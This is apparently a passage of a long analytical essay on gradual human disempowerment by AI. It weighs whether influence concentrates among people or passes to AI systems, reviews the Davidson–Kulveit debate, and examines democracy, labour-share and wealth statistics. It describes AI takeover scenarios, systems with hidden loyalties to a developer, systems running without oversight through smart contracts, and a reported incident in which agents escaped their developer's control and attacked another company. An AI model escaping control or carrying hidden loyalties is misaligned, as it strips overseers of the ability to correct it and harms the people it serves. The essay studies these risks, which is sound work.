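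The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. One policy that Growiec and colleagues favour is universal basic capital, which gives everyone rights to a share of capital income. In the example, giving each of the 100 people an equal stake in the AI systems would restore both numbers to their baseline if stakeholders could direct the systems. If nobody could direct them, people would have more income but H would stay at 0.5. Growiec and colleagues assume in their policy analysis that humanity has avoided an AI takeover, so they don't claim that redistribution would reverse one.

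### Legal owners and apparent actors

A register listing the owner of every AI system would help an investigator. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes something close to this, in which the law would create "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run. Each action on a company's behalf would need a digital certificate, so the authorities could trace it to the owners.

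Under such a law, an investigator who credited every action to the registered owners would always find that H is 1. But Arbel and colleagues expect that owners often won't be able to predict or monitor what their AI systems do, which is why they want to be able to penalise the companies themselves. The register would help courts decide whom to hold responsible, but it would be weak evidence of influence. A missing owner is also weak evidence because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, people who might be liable for harm done by their AI agents have a reason to make those agents hard to trace. Some apparent loss to AI could therefore be concentration among people who are hiding.

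Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, make it much easier for an AI system to count as a holder. They argue that some systems are already centres of power alongside people, states and firms. In their test, an entity is an actor if others treat its outputs as decisions, must adapt to its operations, and can't easily bypass or override it.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give the example of fraud-detection software that freezes bank accounts. Customers can't override the software, but the bank presumably can change its settings or replace it. If so, the software passes the test from the customers' side even though the bank has the influence. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that their claim is about how AI systems function in institutions, and their test may help regulators notice systems that the law overlooks. But an investigator who used it to calculate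 H would count a lot of concentration as transfer. She needs to ask whether anyone, including the people who run the system, can override it.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Shares always add up to 1, but the total amount of influence can change, as it did when the committee switched from unanimity to majority rule. If AI tripled the total while H fell from 1 to 0.5, people would together have 1.5 times the influence they started with. If a breakdown destroyed most of everyone's ability to bring things about, both numbers might stay the same. An investigator therefore also needs some absolute measure of what people can do.

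One side's loss need not equal the other's gain either. Oberman measures the power of a person and of her AI adviser separately, and requires that an adviser whose messages have no effect score exactly zero. He argues that a single measure for both would either count the person's own resourcefulness as the adviser's power or miss messages that change nothing now but close off her options. Turning his two measures into shares of one total would require a further assumption about how to compare them.

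Influence in different areas of life also has no common unit. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator can describe AI's economic role, because investment, adoption by firms, robot installations and data-centre electricity use belong to different sets of statistics. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. Suppose people hold 90% of the influence over laws and 40% over investment. H is 0.65 if the two count equally and 0.8 if laws count four times as much, and the data don't determine which weights are right.

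Reporting each area separately avoids this, but an investigator may overlook people who are powerful in several areas. Suppose ten people each hold 10% of the influence over laws, and ten people each hold 10% of the influence over investment. Each area has 10 effective holders. With the areas weighted equally, there are 10 effective holders overall if the two groups are the same people, and 20 if they have no one in common. *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration* handles the same problem with shops by separating the chance that two dollars spent in the same market go to one firm from the chance that two dollars spent in different markets do.

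The number of AI holders is also uncertain. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household's AI agent that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and they ask whether this makes one agent or 18. They would define an agent by its stable, coherent goals, so copies with the same goals could count as one. They expect each A-corp to end up controlled by systems with the same goals, because AI systems that managed a company's money would share control only with such systems. Counting one agent or 18 can change the pooled index greatly, but it affects neither H nor the effective number of human holders, which is a practical advantage of reporting those two.

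Finally, shares describe one moment, and people may be able to take back what they have delegated. OpenAI lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and later contained them, so a measurement taken during the attack would have recorded a temporary loss. Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent when people have permanently lost any realistic means of revising a delegation. A fall in H to 0.5 that people could reverse within a week is a much smaller problem than an H of 0.9 that can only fall.

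### Signs that separate the two cases

Measures of how much work AI does, like Anthropic's index, don't show who decides. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, but that share could be the same whether or not owners direct the systems. They also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. This comes closer to measuring 1 − H, but it also counts spending that the owner wants, such as when a system pays the electricity bill.

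Better evidence comes from seeing whether outcomes change when owners change their minds. Suppose the ten owners in the example want their AI systems to pay for a clinic, but the systems had planned a data centre. If the clinic is built, the owners have influence over that choice. If the systems had planned the clinic anyway, the result is uninformative, like the British crown's long record of approving every bill. The change also has to be big enough to matter, because a system that lets its owners choose the clinic's colour may still decide whether to build it.

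An investigator also has to test the influence of the right people. In a fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a council of officials and executives directs US AI development using systems built by a company called Apex. The systems' advice subtly favours Apex, and a presidential proposal to block one of its mergers is quietly dropped. An investigator who varied only what the president wanted would find no effect, and might conclude that AI systems had taken over. She would detect the concentration of power only if she also varied what Apex's executives wanted. This is hard because people who have built hidden loyalties into a system won't agree to be tested. If she finds no human whose wishes affect the outcome, the strength of that evidence for loss to AI therefore depends on how thoroughly she searched.

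It is easier to observe how disruptive reversing the delegation would be. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system and train staff to work with it, until removing it becomes highly disruptive. An owner's right to switch the system off gives little control if doing so would bankrupt them within a month. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility, in which automated payments and smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically) would let a system run indefinitely without human oversight. Such a system might have a legal owner who had no practical way to stop it.

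Institutions could practise working without AI to measure how hard it would be to take the work back. A firm might run one department without its AI systems for a day each year and record how much work it completes. If it managed 80% in the first year and 15% in the fifth, its managers would be losing the ability to take the work back, even if the systems had followed every order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that longitudinal studies might detect disempowerment before its worst effects, and a yearly drill would provide data for one. A single firm may also be unable to give up AI without losing customers to rivals, even if all the firms in an industry could do so together.

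Tracing who profits from AI systems is the easiest check and the least reliable. If the profits go to ten identifiable people, they are the obvious people to test for influence. But someone can receive money without deciding anything, like a child who inherits a trust fund, and in relative disempowerment many people would be in that position. If AI systems spend all their earnings on more computing power, this could be a sign that influence has passed to the AI systems, or their owners may prefer growth to dividends.

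| Situation | Do outcomes follow the owners' changes of mind? | Can the owners take the work back? | Who gets the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the owners | Yes | Usually, at a bearable cost | The owners |
| Concentration in a developer with hidden control | No, they follow the developer's | Perhaps, if the owners find out | Often the developer |
| Transfer to AI, with owners still receiving income | No | No | The owners |
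| Transfer to AI, with systems keeping their earnings | No | No | No identifiable person |

The signs can conflict when an owner gets whatever she asks for but can't run her firm without the systems that provide it. Her influence is real as long as the systems comply, so an investigator should credit their work to her and record concentration. The investigator should also report, beside the two numbers, how hard the dependence would be to reverse, because if the systems stopped complying, the owner would have no other way to get the work done, and H would drop before anyone could train replacements.

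## Is loss to AI a separate thing if AI systems obey their owners?

If an owner gets whatever she asks of her AI systems, it is hard to see how she could be losing influence to them. Tom Davidson applied this thought to the whole gradual disempowerment hypothesis in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He concluded that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or end with power concentrated among humans. He finds the hypothesis useful for thinking about those two risks, but doesn't count it as an important risk of its own.

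To count as a separate risk, a scenario would have to work without misaligned AI, disempower all humans, and be about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI. Davidson knew of none that met all three conditions. He thought everyone could lose influence even if researchers had solved alignment, but guessed that this was a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The guess comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. One of the paper's authors objected that a risk can be worth considering without being as plausible as the worst ones, and Davidson qualified his summary in response.

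### Two meanings of "aligned"

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "aligned". Jan Kulveit replied that, in a fairly common sense, an AI system is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between the developer's wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad". He thinks people can lose influence to AI that is aligned in this sense, and that the loss need not end in concentration of power. He accepts Davidson's claim for AI that is aligned in a much more demanding sense, meaning that it would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want together if they knew more and had thought harder.

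Suppose an investor tells her AI system to earn as much as it can and not to bother her with details. It buys shares in media companies that campaign for machines to own property, because those companies are profitable. The system did what she wanted, so it is aligned in Kulveit's common sense of the word, but it is not aligned in the demanding sense if she would be appalled on reflection. Davidson and Kulveit could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether misaligned AI was to blame.

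But the dispute goes beyond wording, since Davidson accepted Kulveit's common definition and still disagreed. He would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power if AI systems settled conflicts between people's wants as well as a fairly competent person would. A co-author of Kulveit's replied that requiring misalignment is a very weak condition, because current systems aren't aligned.

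Davidson finds the hypothesis most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He doubts that this state would last, because developers could have millions of AI systems work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Systems aligned enough to help would make their successors better aligned, while any that sabotaged the work would be power-seeking AI, which is a familiar danger. He allows that this state could last if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

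Even perfect obedience governs only the relationship between an owner and her AI systems. She also depends on a state that protects her property, a culture that shapes what she wants, and what her rivals do. Most of the exchange is about these dependencies.

### Living off investments

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages. But some humans will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, he expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because developers can quickly build more computing power and run more copies. A system that spends its whole wage on computing power can't save. If AI wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, with 60 going to AI systems as wages and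 40 to human owners. Even a 50% tax on the AI systems' wages would raise the human share to 70.

One critic compared AI systems with corporations, some of which earn more than they spend despite competition, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages. How much this matters depends on growth rates. If AI systems started with 1% of all capital and their capital grew by 10% a year, while people's grew by 5% because they spent more of what they earned, AI systems would own half of all capital after about 99 years. If AI systems' capital grew by 20% a year, this would take about 34 years. Davidson expects some people to keep up by investing nearly everything they have, since staying alive would cost them very little.

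He also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own anything, since an owner can let a system trade without oversight and still keep the profits. Arbel and colleagues suggest, however, that if an AI-run company is doing well, its owners might rationally pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. They expect politics to limit the result. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, tie a company's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness, or require developers to vary their training methods so that AI systems don't all end up with the same goals.

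Kulveit worries more about what people could keep than about what AI systems might own. Investors may struggle to get a share of the whole economy while technology is rapidly changing which firms matter. The state also has to enforce property and taxation, so he thinks people without wages would depend on it more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state.

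A commenter who answered on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that wages limit how much a person can lose to theft. A woman who earns 30,000 a year and has 100,000 in savings can lose the savings and still live on her wage. If she instead lives on 30,000 a year from 600,000 in shares and a government seizes them, she has nothing to live on. This is a good answer, and it also applies to one of Davidson's own proposals, in which the state would give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns. People would no longer need a yearly payment from the state, but they would still depend on the state not to take their shares.

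The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice. The commenter suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection rules and of regulation that discourages companies from listing their shares. Another participant replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they favour the humans who do have access. The commenter then argued that AI systems inside the most successful companies could multiply quickly. The other participant still saw no reason for these systems to gain faster than people with the same access and AI assistance.

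Davidson has the stronger economic argument, at least on who gains. When a government seizes shares or only insiders can buy them, influence moves from many people to a few. For influence to move to AI, AI systems would have to build up assets that nobody directs, and people would have to allow that. But he tracks income, and owners can receive income without having influence, as Kulveit's example of customs collected in the king's name was meant to show.

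### Who shapes the owners' wants?

Davidson expects AI to produce most culture, but he thinks people will still control it as long as they have most of the money, because producers will have to make what people will pay for. He accepts that some content will exploit people's weaknesses, but he expects the people it exploits to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who choose better content and do well.

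Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as fixed, as economists often do, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture would then greatly influence what buyers want. As an example, he said that people in India and Pakistan with almost no money ran anonymous political accounts on Twitter (now X) that influenced right-wing American users, including Elon Musk, who was more than ten million times as rich.

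Davidson replied that nobody owned the people behind the accounts, whereas humans will own and control the AI systems that produce culture, and so will still control what shapes human preferences. The commenter speaking for Kulveit answered that people already produce clickbait because it pays, and that companies with human shareholders could run obedient AI systems that compete to make the most addictive content, even if none of the shareholders wanted to live in the resulting culture.

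This reply is strong because owning one producer gives little influence over a whole culture. If a shareholder persuaded her company to stop making clickbait, readers would find it elsewhere. Under the counterfactual test, she would have influence over her company's output but almost none over what people read. Her influence under the test would also include decisions based on wants that her own media diet created.

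Another participant in the discussion used the French court to argue for more optimism. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although he was hostile to its interests, because hardly any writer who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content and their opponents for 99%, both sides' material might be about as engaging as people can take in, and readers could choose whichever appealed to them more. This is plausible for essays and films, but less convincing for people's sense of what their friends believe or what is normal, which they pick up from whatever most of those around them are saying.

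They also disagreed about speed. Davidson noted that cultures often change radically when older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. One of his critics replied that older people usually lose cultural influence well before they die, when they stop working and fall out of touch, and that the same would happen to almost everyone once AI took over their roles.

### When every leader hands over because the others do

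The competition argument is the best argument that people could lose influence even if AI systems obey their owners. Suppose two leaders decide each year whether to keep people in charge of important decisions or hand these to AI systems that follow orders but work too fast for anyone to check. Each number is the value of a result to the leader making the choice.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival hands over |
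|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps people in charge | 3 | 1 |
| Leader hands over | 4 | 2 |

Each leader does better by one point if she hands over, whatever her rival does. Both therefore hand over and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Every AI system obeys its leader throughout. Neither leader decides on the result, since a leader who held back alone would get 1 and her rival would still hand over.

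Davidson answers that the same few leaders face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation possible. Suppose two of them agree to keep people in charge, and if one breaks the agreement, the other hands over to AI for good. A leader who keeps her word gets 3 every year. If she breaks it, she gets 4 once and then 2 a year. Keeping the agreement is better for her if she values each year at least half as much as the year before. But if her rival would take ten years to notice the breach, she would have to value each year at least about 93% as much as the year before. If handing over first gave her a lead that her rival could never close, no later punishment could make her regret it.

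Davidson thinks an agreement is more likely because so few people would be involved. He expects a few countries, mainly the United States and China, and a few AI companies to dominate, with dozens of people controlling them. If researchers had solved alignment, these people would have truthful advisers, far more intelligent than themselves, who could warn them if they were about to lose power. At worst, they could wait in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take control of what the systems had won.

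He then tried to make the best case against his own view. In that scenario there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, so hundreds of people would have to agree. They don't expect to die, which weakens their selfish reasons to act, and they adopt ideologies in which nothing of value is being lost. Some refuse any deal with people they regard as wicked. Agreements are also hard to verify. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another's, and the second country would fear that the inspector was leaking its secrets. One of the paper's authors added that even willing partners would have to bargain over how to share the gains from cooperating, and that there is no obviously correct way to divide them.

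Truthful advisers may not be available either. In Davidson's scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling models whose warnings make the companies look bad, and eventually the companies' own staff believe the flattering version. He found this more convincing than he expected, but not likely. AI systems have to be truthful about things people can check, and he thinks this honesty might extend to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own use.

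The co-author's main objection was that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI. Developers could then know how to build aligned systems but not use them, because competitors using unsafe AI would overtake them. Davidson would classify the result as misalignment. But he accepted that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned AI, and he found this argument better than the one about the economy, culture and states undermining one another. The remaining disagreement is about whether to name the danger after the misaligned systems or the competitive pressure to use them.

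*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further than either, treating this as the default outcome. It claims that even if each system is aligned with its user and developer, people will voluntarily give AI more and more power until it controls the future. The pressure it describes is plausible, but people under that pressure could change the default by making agreements. Davidson and his critics disagree about how often they would.

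### An old trend or a break?

People also lost influence to large organisations long before AI. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Kulveit and colleagues overstate how healthy society was before AI. It cites a survey in which the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and a study of US policy by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites. On this view, AI will speed up a decline that had already begun, and weakened institutions will be slower to respond.

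Others, including David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect past patterns to stop holding once AI makes people redundant. Even very bad governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and one participant in the exchange with Davidson suggested that this is because the governments needed them. Davidson agrees about culture, since cultures that made people unproductive used to fail and might no longer do so.

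The two views lead to different forecasts. If AI continues the old trend, the best guess is that influence will become more concentrated, because in the older cases citizens lost influence to other people, such as owners and officials. If AI breaks with that trend, the record of those cases, including the evidence on oil states, is a poor guide. Even then, rulers would lose influence only if competition or culture affected them as well.

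### Treating human power grabs as their own problem

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, lists extreme power concentration separately from takeover by power-seeking AI, which it ranks as the most pressing problem. It defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. A power grab could cause this, but a coup in one country would not be enough, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today. A company or country might also grow richer than everyone else combined, or powerful people might use AI to keep others from understanding what was happening and organising against it.

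Like Kulveit and colleagues, 80,000 Hours argues that governments would have less reason to serve citizens whose taxes they no longer needed. But in its account, huge AI companies gain the influence that citizens lose, so some people benefit. This difference affects which precautions seem urgent. Sharing access to the best models among several parties could prevent concentration of power, but if competition makes people hand over control, more competitors could make the problem worse. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single dominant developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety. It also notes that some measures help with both problems. Audits of AI systems' actual goals, for example, can detect loyalty to an executive as well as goals that nobody chose.

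*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a trade-off between the two dangers. AI that fully obeys people can't take power from all of them against their will, but it may give the few who control it more power than any earlier technology could have given them, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much. This supports Davidson's division into two risks, since better obedience reduces the danger from AI and increases the danger from its owners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also treats power concentration as a distinct risk, but its examples of concentration in states include automated systems that make many decisions without meaningful oversight. If no official effectively decides what those systems do, they are examples of transfer to AI.

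Sienicki and Sienicki caution that concentrated influence alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. To establish that, an argument must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would have no force if AI did the economic and military work, and that a power ruling the whole world would have no foreign rival to threaten it. It adds that a government run by AI could go on applying a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator's death.

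The dead dictator is a problem for Davidson's division. Suppose the AI systems keep following his last instructions exactly after he dies and accept no new ones. While he lived, this was plainly a case of concentration. After his death, no living person's change of mind affects what the systems do. By the definition used for a transfer to AI, influence has then passed to the systems, although they never disobeyed anyone.

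### Would people really stand by?

Much of this argument concerns leaders and owners, as if everyone else would do nothing. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises gradual scenarios for the same omission in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the reactions that could slow or reverse the process.

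Jedlička describes several social mechanisms. People act on their beliefs about AI, and this can affect what happens, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People also organise, as the Luddites did against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did in 2023, when their strike demands included rules on AI. Some grow attached to AI companions, while others resist systems that seem to limit their freedom. Early choices can be hard to undo. Europe, China and the United States regulate AI so differently that a uniform worldwide decline in human influence seems unlikely. Jedlička also imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and people it has displaced.

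He calls the turning point a "social singularity". The expectation of extremely powerful AI could disrupt society enough to redirect or stop the technology before anyone builds it. Predicting disempowerment might then help to prevent it.

This is a fair criticism of a scenario that runs to its end without interruption, but it doesn't show that people would win. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was short-lived. He also accepts that a suppressed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, and expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent it. Jedlička offers his historical cases as aids to thought, not as predictions.

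His argument also bears on Davidson's side. Displaced workers would probably fight the companies and governments that deploy AI, so the conflict would be between groups of people. If the companies won, power would become more concentrated. Resistance could also speed up the loss it was meant to stop if rulers who feared unrest automated their police faster.

### Which observations would settle it?

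Both sides expect much the same early stages. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting on its own. Workers who lose to such a team lose influence partly to the people in it, so on either view the first losses will look like concentration of influence.

| Observation, assuming that AI systems follow orders | If obedient AI only concentrates influence | If people can also lose influence to obedient AI |
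|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income falls | Expected | Expected |
| Leaders approve nearly everything AI recommends | Expected | Expected |
| Most citizens lose influence over policy | Expected | Expected |
| Leaders who dislike the result agree to reverse it, and succeed | Expected | Unlikely |
| Leaders who dislike the result try together to reverse it, and fail | Unlikely | Expected |
| AI systems build up assets that no person directs | Unlikely | Possible |
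| The AI-made media that owners see lastingly changes what they ask of their AI systems | A small effect | A large effect |

The first three rows don't support either side, although people often cite such trends as evidence of disempowerment. The fourth and fifth need a joint attempt, because a company that restored human review on its own might lose its customers. Even a failed joint attempt is ambiguous. Competition might have been too strong for the leaders, or one of them might have secretly benefited and blocked the agreement, which would be concentration of power.

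The last row could be tested now. Researchers could randomly assign business owners to different AI-made news feeds for a year, then compare the instructions they gave their AI systems before and after. A lasting difference would support Kulveit's claim that culture shapes what owners want. One group would need a feed made by people, to separate the effect of AI from the effect of media generally.

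The table's assumption that AI systems obey their owners also has to be checked. Both sides expect people to lose influence to systems that quietly disobey, so such a loss is not evidence about obedient AI. After an apparent loss, an investigator would therefore have to establish whether the systems had followed their instructions, which gets harder as they do more of the work too quickly for people to monitor.

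Davidson thinks the slowness of gradual disempowerment is a reason to postpone most work on it, since people will understand it better as it unfolds and can use AI to respond. A coup might leave no time for either. But evidence that he is wrong would come late, when leaders are losing influence and may be unable to act on it. Rival companies could test sooner whether they are still able to act by rehearsing a joint pause, in which each company restores human review for a week while the others check that it has.

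## What do existing statistics show, and does the answer change with the unit?

Governments and research groups already publish long series of figures that people cite as evidence of lost influence. Three of the best known cover democracy, labour's share of income, and wealth. In each, the conclusion depends on whose situation the statistician averages, and none of them measures what AI systems decide.

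### Democracy by country and by person

The Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) average the index over the world in several ways.

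| What counts equally | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| Each person | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| Each dollar of GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

All three averages fell, but the average person's loss is about three times as large as the average country's, and it began earlier. In some regions, the average person lost ground while the average country changed little. The average country in South and Central Asia has been fairly stable, while the average person there is back to the level of 1976, largely because of India. In East Asia and the Pacific, small states such as Fiji and Timor-Leste improved while Indonesia and the Philippines declined, so the country average has barely moved since the mid-2000s and the average person's level has slowly fallen.

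The averages also respond very differently to a change in one large country. V-Dem found that democracy stayed relatively stable in the vast majority of countries over the past year but fell by 0.18 in the United States. That drop lowers the unweighted average of 179 countries by about 0.001. It lowers the population-weighted average by about 0.0075, since 343 million of the world's 8.2 billion people live in the US. If the US produces a quarter of the world's output, it lowers the GDP-weighted average by 0.045.

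Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population. They argue that democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people have it, and they don't think progress in small countries makes up for decline in large ones. This is a good reason if the question is about people. A country average suits other questions, such as how democratic the members of the UN General Assembly are, since each has one vote.

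Weighting the index by population doesn't make it a measure of individuals, because everyone in India gets India's score, whether they are related to a minister or belong to a persecuted minority. The average can also fall without any country becoming less democratic. If two countries of 100 million people score 0.8 and 0.2, the average person scores 0.5. If the second country's population then doubles, the average drops to 0.4.

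Most of what the index has recorded looks like concentration. In the US, the measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, so influence moved from one group of people to a smaller one. The index might also register a transfer to AI, because the project's definition of democracy requires that elected officials hold power in practice. An expert who thought AI systems were making a government's decisions could lower its score. But she would also lower it if generals were making them, and a reader couldn't tell from the score alone which had happened.

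### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of an economy's output that goes to people for their work. In the United States it fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 65% in the early 1950s, according to a chart by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company. These figures cover businesses outside farming. Kulveit and colleagues used data for the whole economy, which partly explains why they could describe the US share as steady at around 60% for over a century.

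Small changes in US workers' share of GDP mean little because the figures can be revised. In August, Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) put the share at 52.9% for the second quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics must have revised that figure upwards since, because 53.0% was the new record low in November.

The World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality* estimates that labour's share of world income fell from about 61% in 1980 to 53% in 2025. The world share can fall even if labour's share doesn't fall in any country. Suppose labour gets 65% of income in one group of countries and 45% in another. If the second group's share of world income grows from a fifth to a half, labour's share of world income falls from 61% to 55%. Some of the real fall probably comes from this kind of shift, since labour's share tends to be lower in poorer regions,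 but capital's share has also risen markedly within East Asia.

The labour share sorts income by type, and most people don't fit neatly into one type. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that, in the version the International Labour Organization compiles for the United Nations, labour income includes wages, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's earnings that pays for their work. A chief executive's salary and a cleaner's both count as labour income, so labour's share would stay the same if executives' pay rose by as much as cleaners' pay fell. A billionaire's dividends and the investment returns that pay a retired teacher's pension both count as capital income.

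Employers pay workers a smaller share of output than they used to, which may leave workers with less leverage. This decline began decades before modern AI. Daily Sabah attributes it to weaker unions and to factories moving overseas, with automation, and potentially AI, contributing more recently. The ILO has warned that generative AI "could exert further downward pressure", according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024), but this is a prediction.

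Even if labour's share of income fell to zero, that wouldn't show that humans had lost influence to AI. The income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and the series doesn't measure whether people or AI systems decide how that capital is used. Labour could get 20% of income both in a country where shareholders tell their AI-run funds what to build and in one where the funds choose and shareholders only collect dividends.

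Labour's share can also overstate human influence. A bank might keep a thousand loan officers on full pay to approve whatever its system recommends. The officers would no longer affect who gets a loan, but labour's share wouldn't change.

### Wealth within countries and across the world

Who gains when income moves from labour to capital depends on who owns the capital. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the richest 10% of the world's people own close to three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half barely 2%. If everyone earned the same return, about $75 of every $100 that moved from wages to capital income would go to the richest tenth and $2 to the poorest half. The fall in labour's share is therefore decent evidence that influence is becoming more concentrated, as long as owners decide what happens to their capital.

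Whether wealth itself is becoming more concentrated depends on which groups are compared. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the same report, finds that over the past three decades the wealth of the poorest half grew faster than that of the richest tenth, at 3.4% a year against 2.9%, but billionaires' wealth grew by 8% a year. Over thirty years, these rates multiply the wealth of the poorest half by 2.7, that of the richest tenth by 2.4, and that of billionaires by 10.

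Wealth looks more equal when we compare countries with one another than when we compare people within them. East Asia's share of the world's wealth rose from about a fifth in 1995 to over a third in 2025, while Europe's fell from over a quarter to 16%. The share of the world's richest 1% who are Chinese rose from about 1% in 1995 to about a sixth now. Over roughly the same period, wealth became more unequal within about 60% of the countries that Disslbacher, Morelli and Targa (2026) studied, with sharp increases in inequality in China, India and North America.

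A small example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the world has two countries with two people each, who own 100 in total.

| | Rich country | Poor country | Rich country's share | Share of the world's two richest people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 and 30 | 10 and 10 | 80% | 80% |
| After | 40 and 20 | 30 and 10 | 60% | 70% |

Inequality has risen within each country but fallen across the world as a whole. The wealthier resident's share of national wealth has gone from 62.5% to 66.7% in the rich country and from 50% to 75% in the poor one, while the effective number of holders worldwide has risen from 2.8 to 3.3.

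*The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) finds much the same pattern in what people spend. In 2000, the richest tenth of the world consumed about 40 times as much per person as the poorest half, and by 2025 the ratio was 18. The paper splits global inequality into a part between countries and a part within them, much as one can split the pooled index of influence between humans and AI systems. Differences between countries made up about 70% of the total in 2000 and have shrunk since, while the part within countries has stayed roughly constant. The paper projects that the part within countries will exceed half of the total by the mid-2030s, although the title of one of its charts implies that it already does. Spending is more evenly spread than wealth, so the falling ratio doesn't contradict the rapid growth of billionaires' fortunes.

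The choice between households and individuals matters too. Disslbacher and colleagues note that series based on individuals generally show more inequality. If two couples each own a house worth the same amount, but in one couple the husband owns all of it, the households are equal and the four people aren't. Household figures don't show that his wife owns none of the house, although surveys of who controls what inside a home can.

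Governments can also be the unit. Their share of all wealth fell from about a fifth to about a seventh between 1995 and 2025, because private wealth grew from about 350% to over 500% of world income while public wealth stayed at 80–90%. In North America and Oceania, governments now owe more than they own. East Asia is the exception, with large and growing public wealth. These figures track which institutions hold resources, and are only weak evidence of whether the people inside those institutions, or the voters behind them, gained any control.

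None of these figures could show a transfer of influence to AI. Wealth statistics attribute companies to the people who own them, so the human share of private wealth is 100% by definition. If an AI-run company stopped taking instructions from its shareholders, reinvested everything it earned and doubled in value, the statistics would show the shareholders getting richer.

### The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose

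Kulveit and colleagues recognise that the usual statistics aren't enough and suggest others for the economy, culture and politics. They also admit that, for many of these systems, nobody has an outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

| Indicator | Level it describes | Does it separate concentration from transfer? | Data by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | A country's economy | No | National accounts have no line for it |
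| Fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Firms | Partly | No general count known; one AI company publishes a related index |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Firms or a whole economy | Partly | Small trials only |
| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | A culture | No | Estimates for web articles |
| Complexity of legislation | A state | No | Yes, but mostly from before AI |

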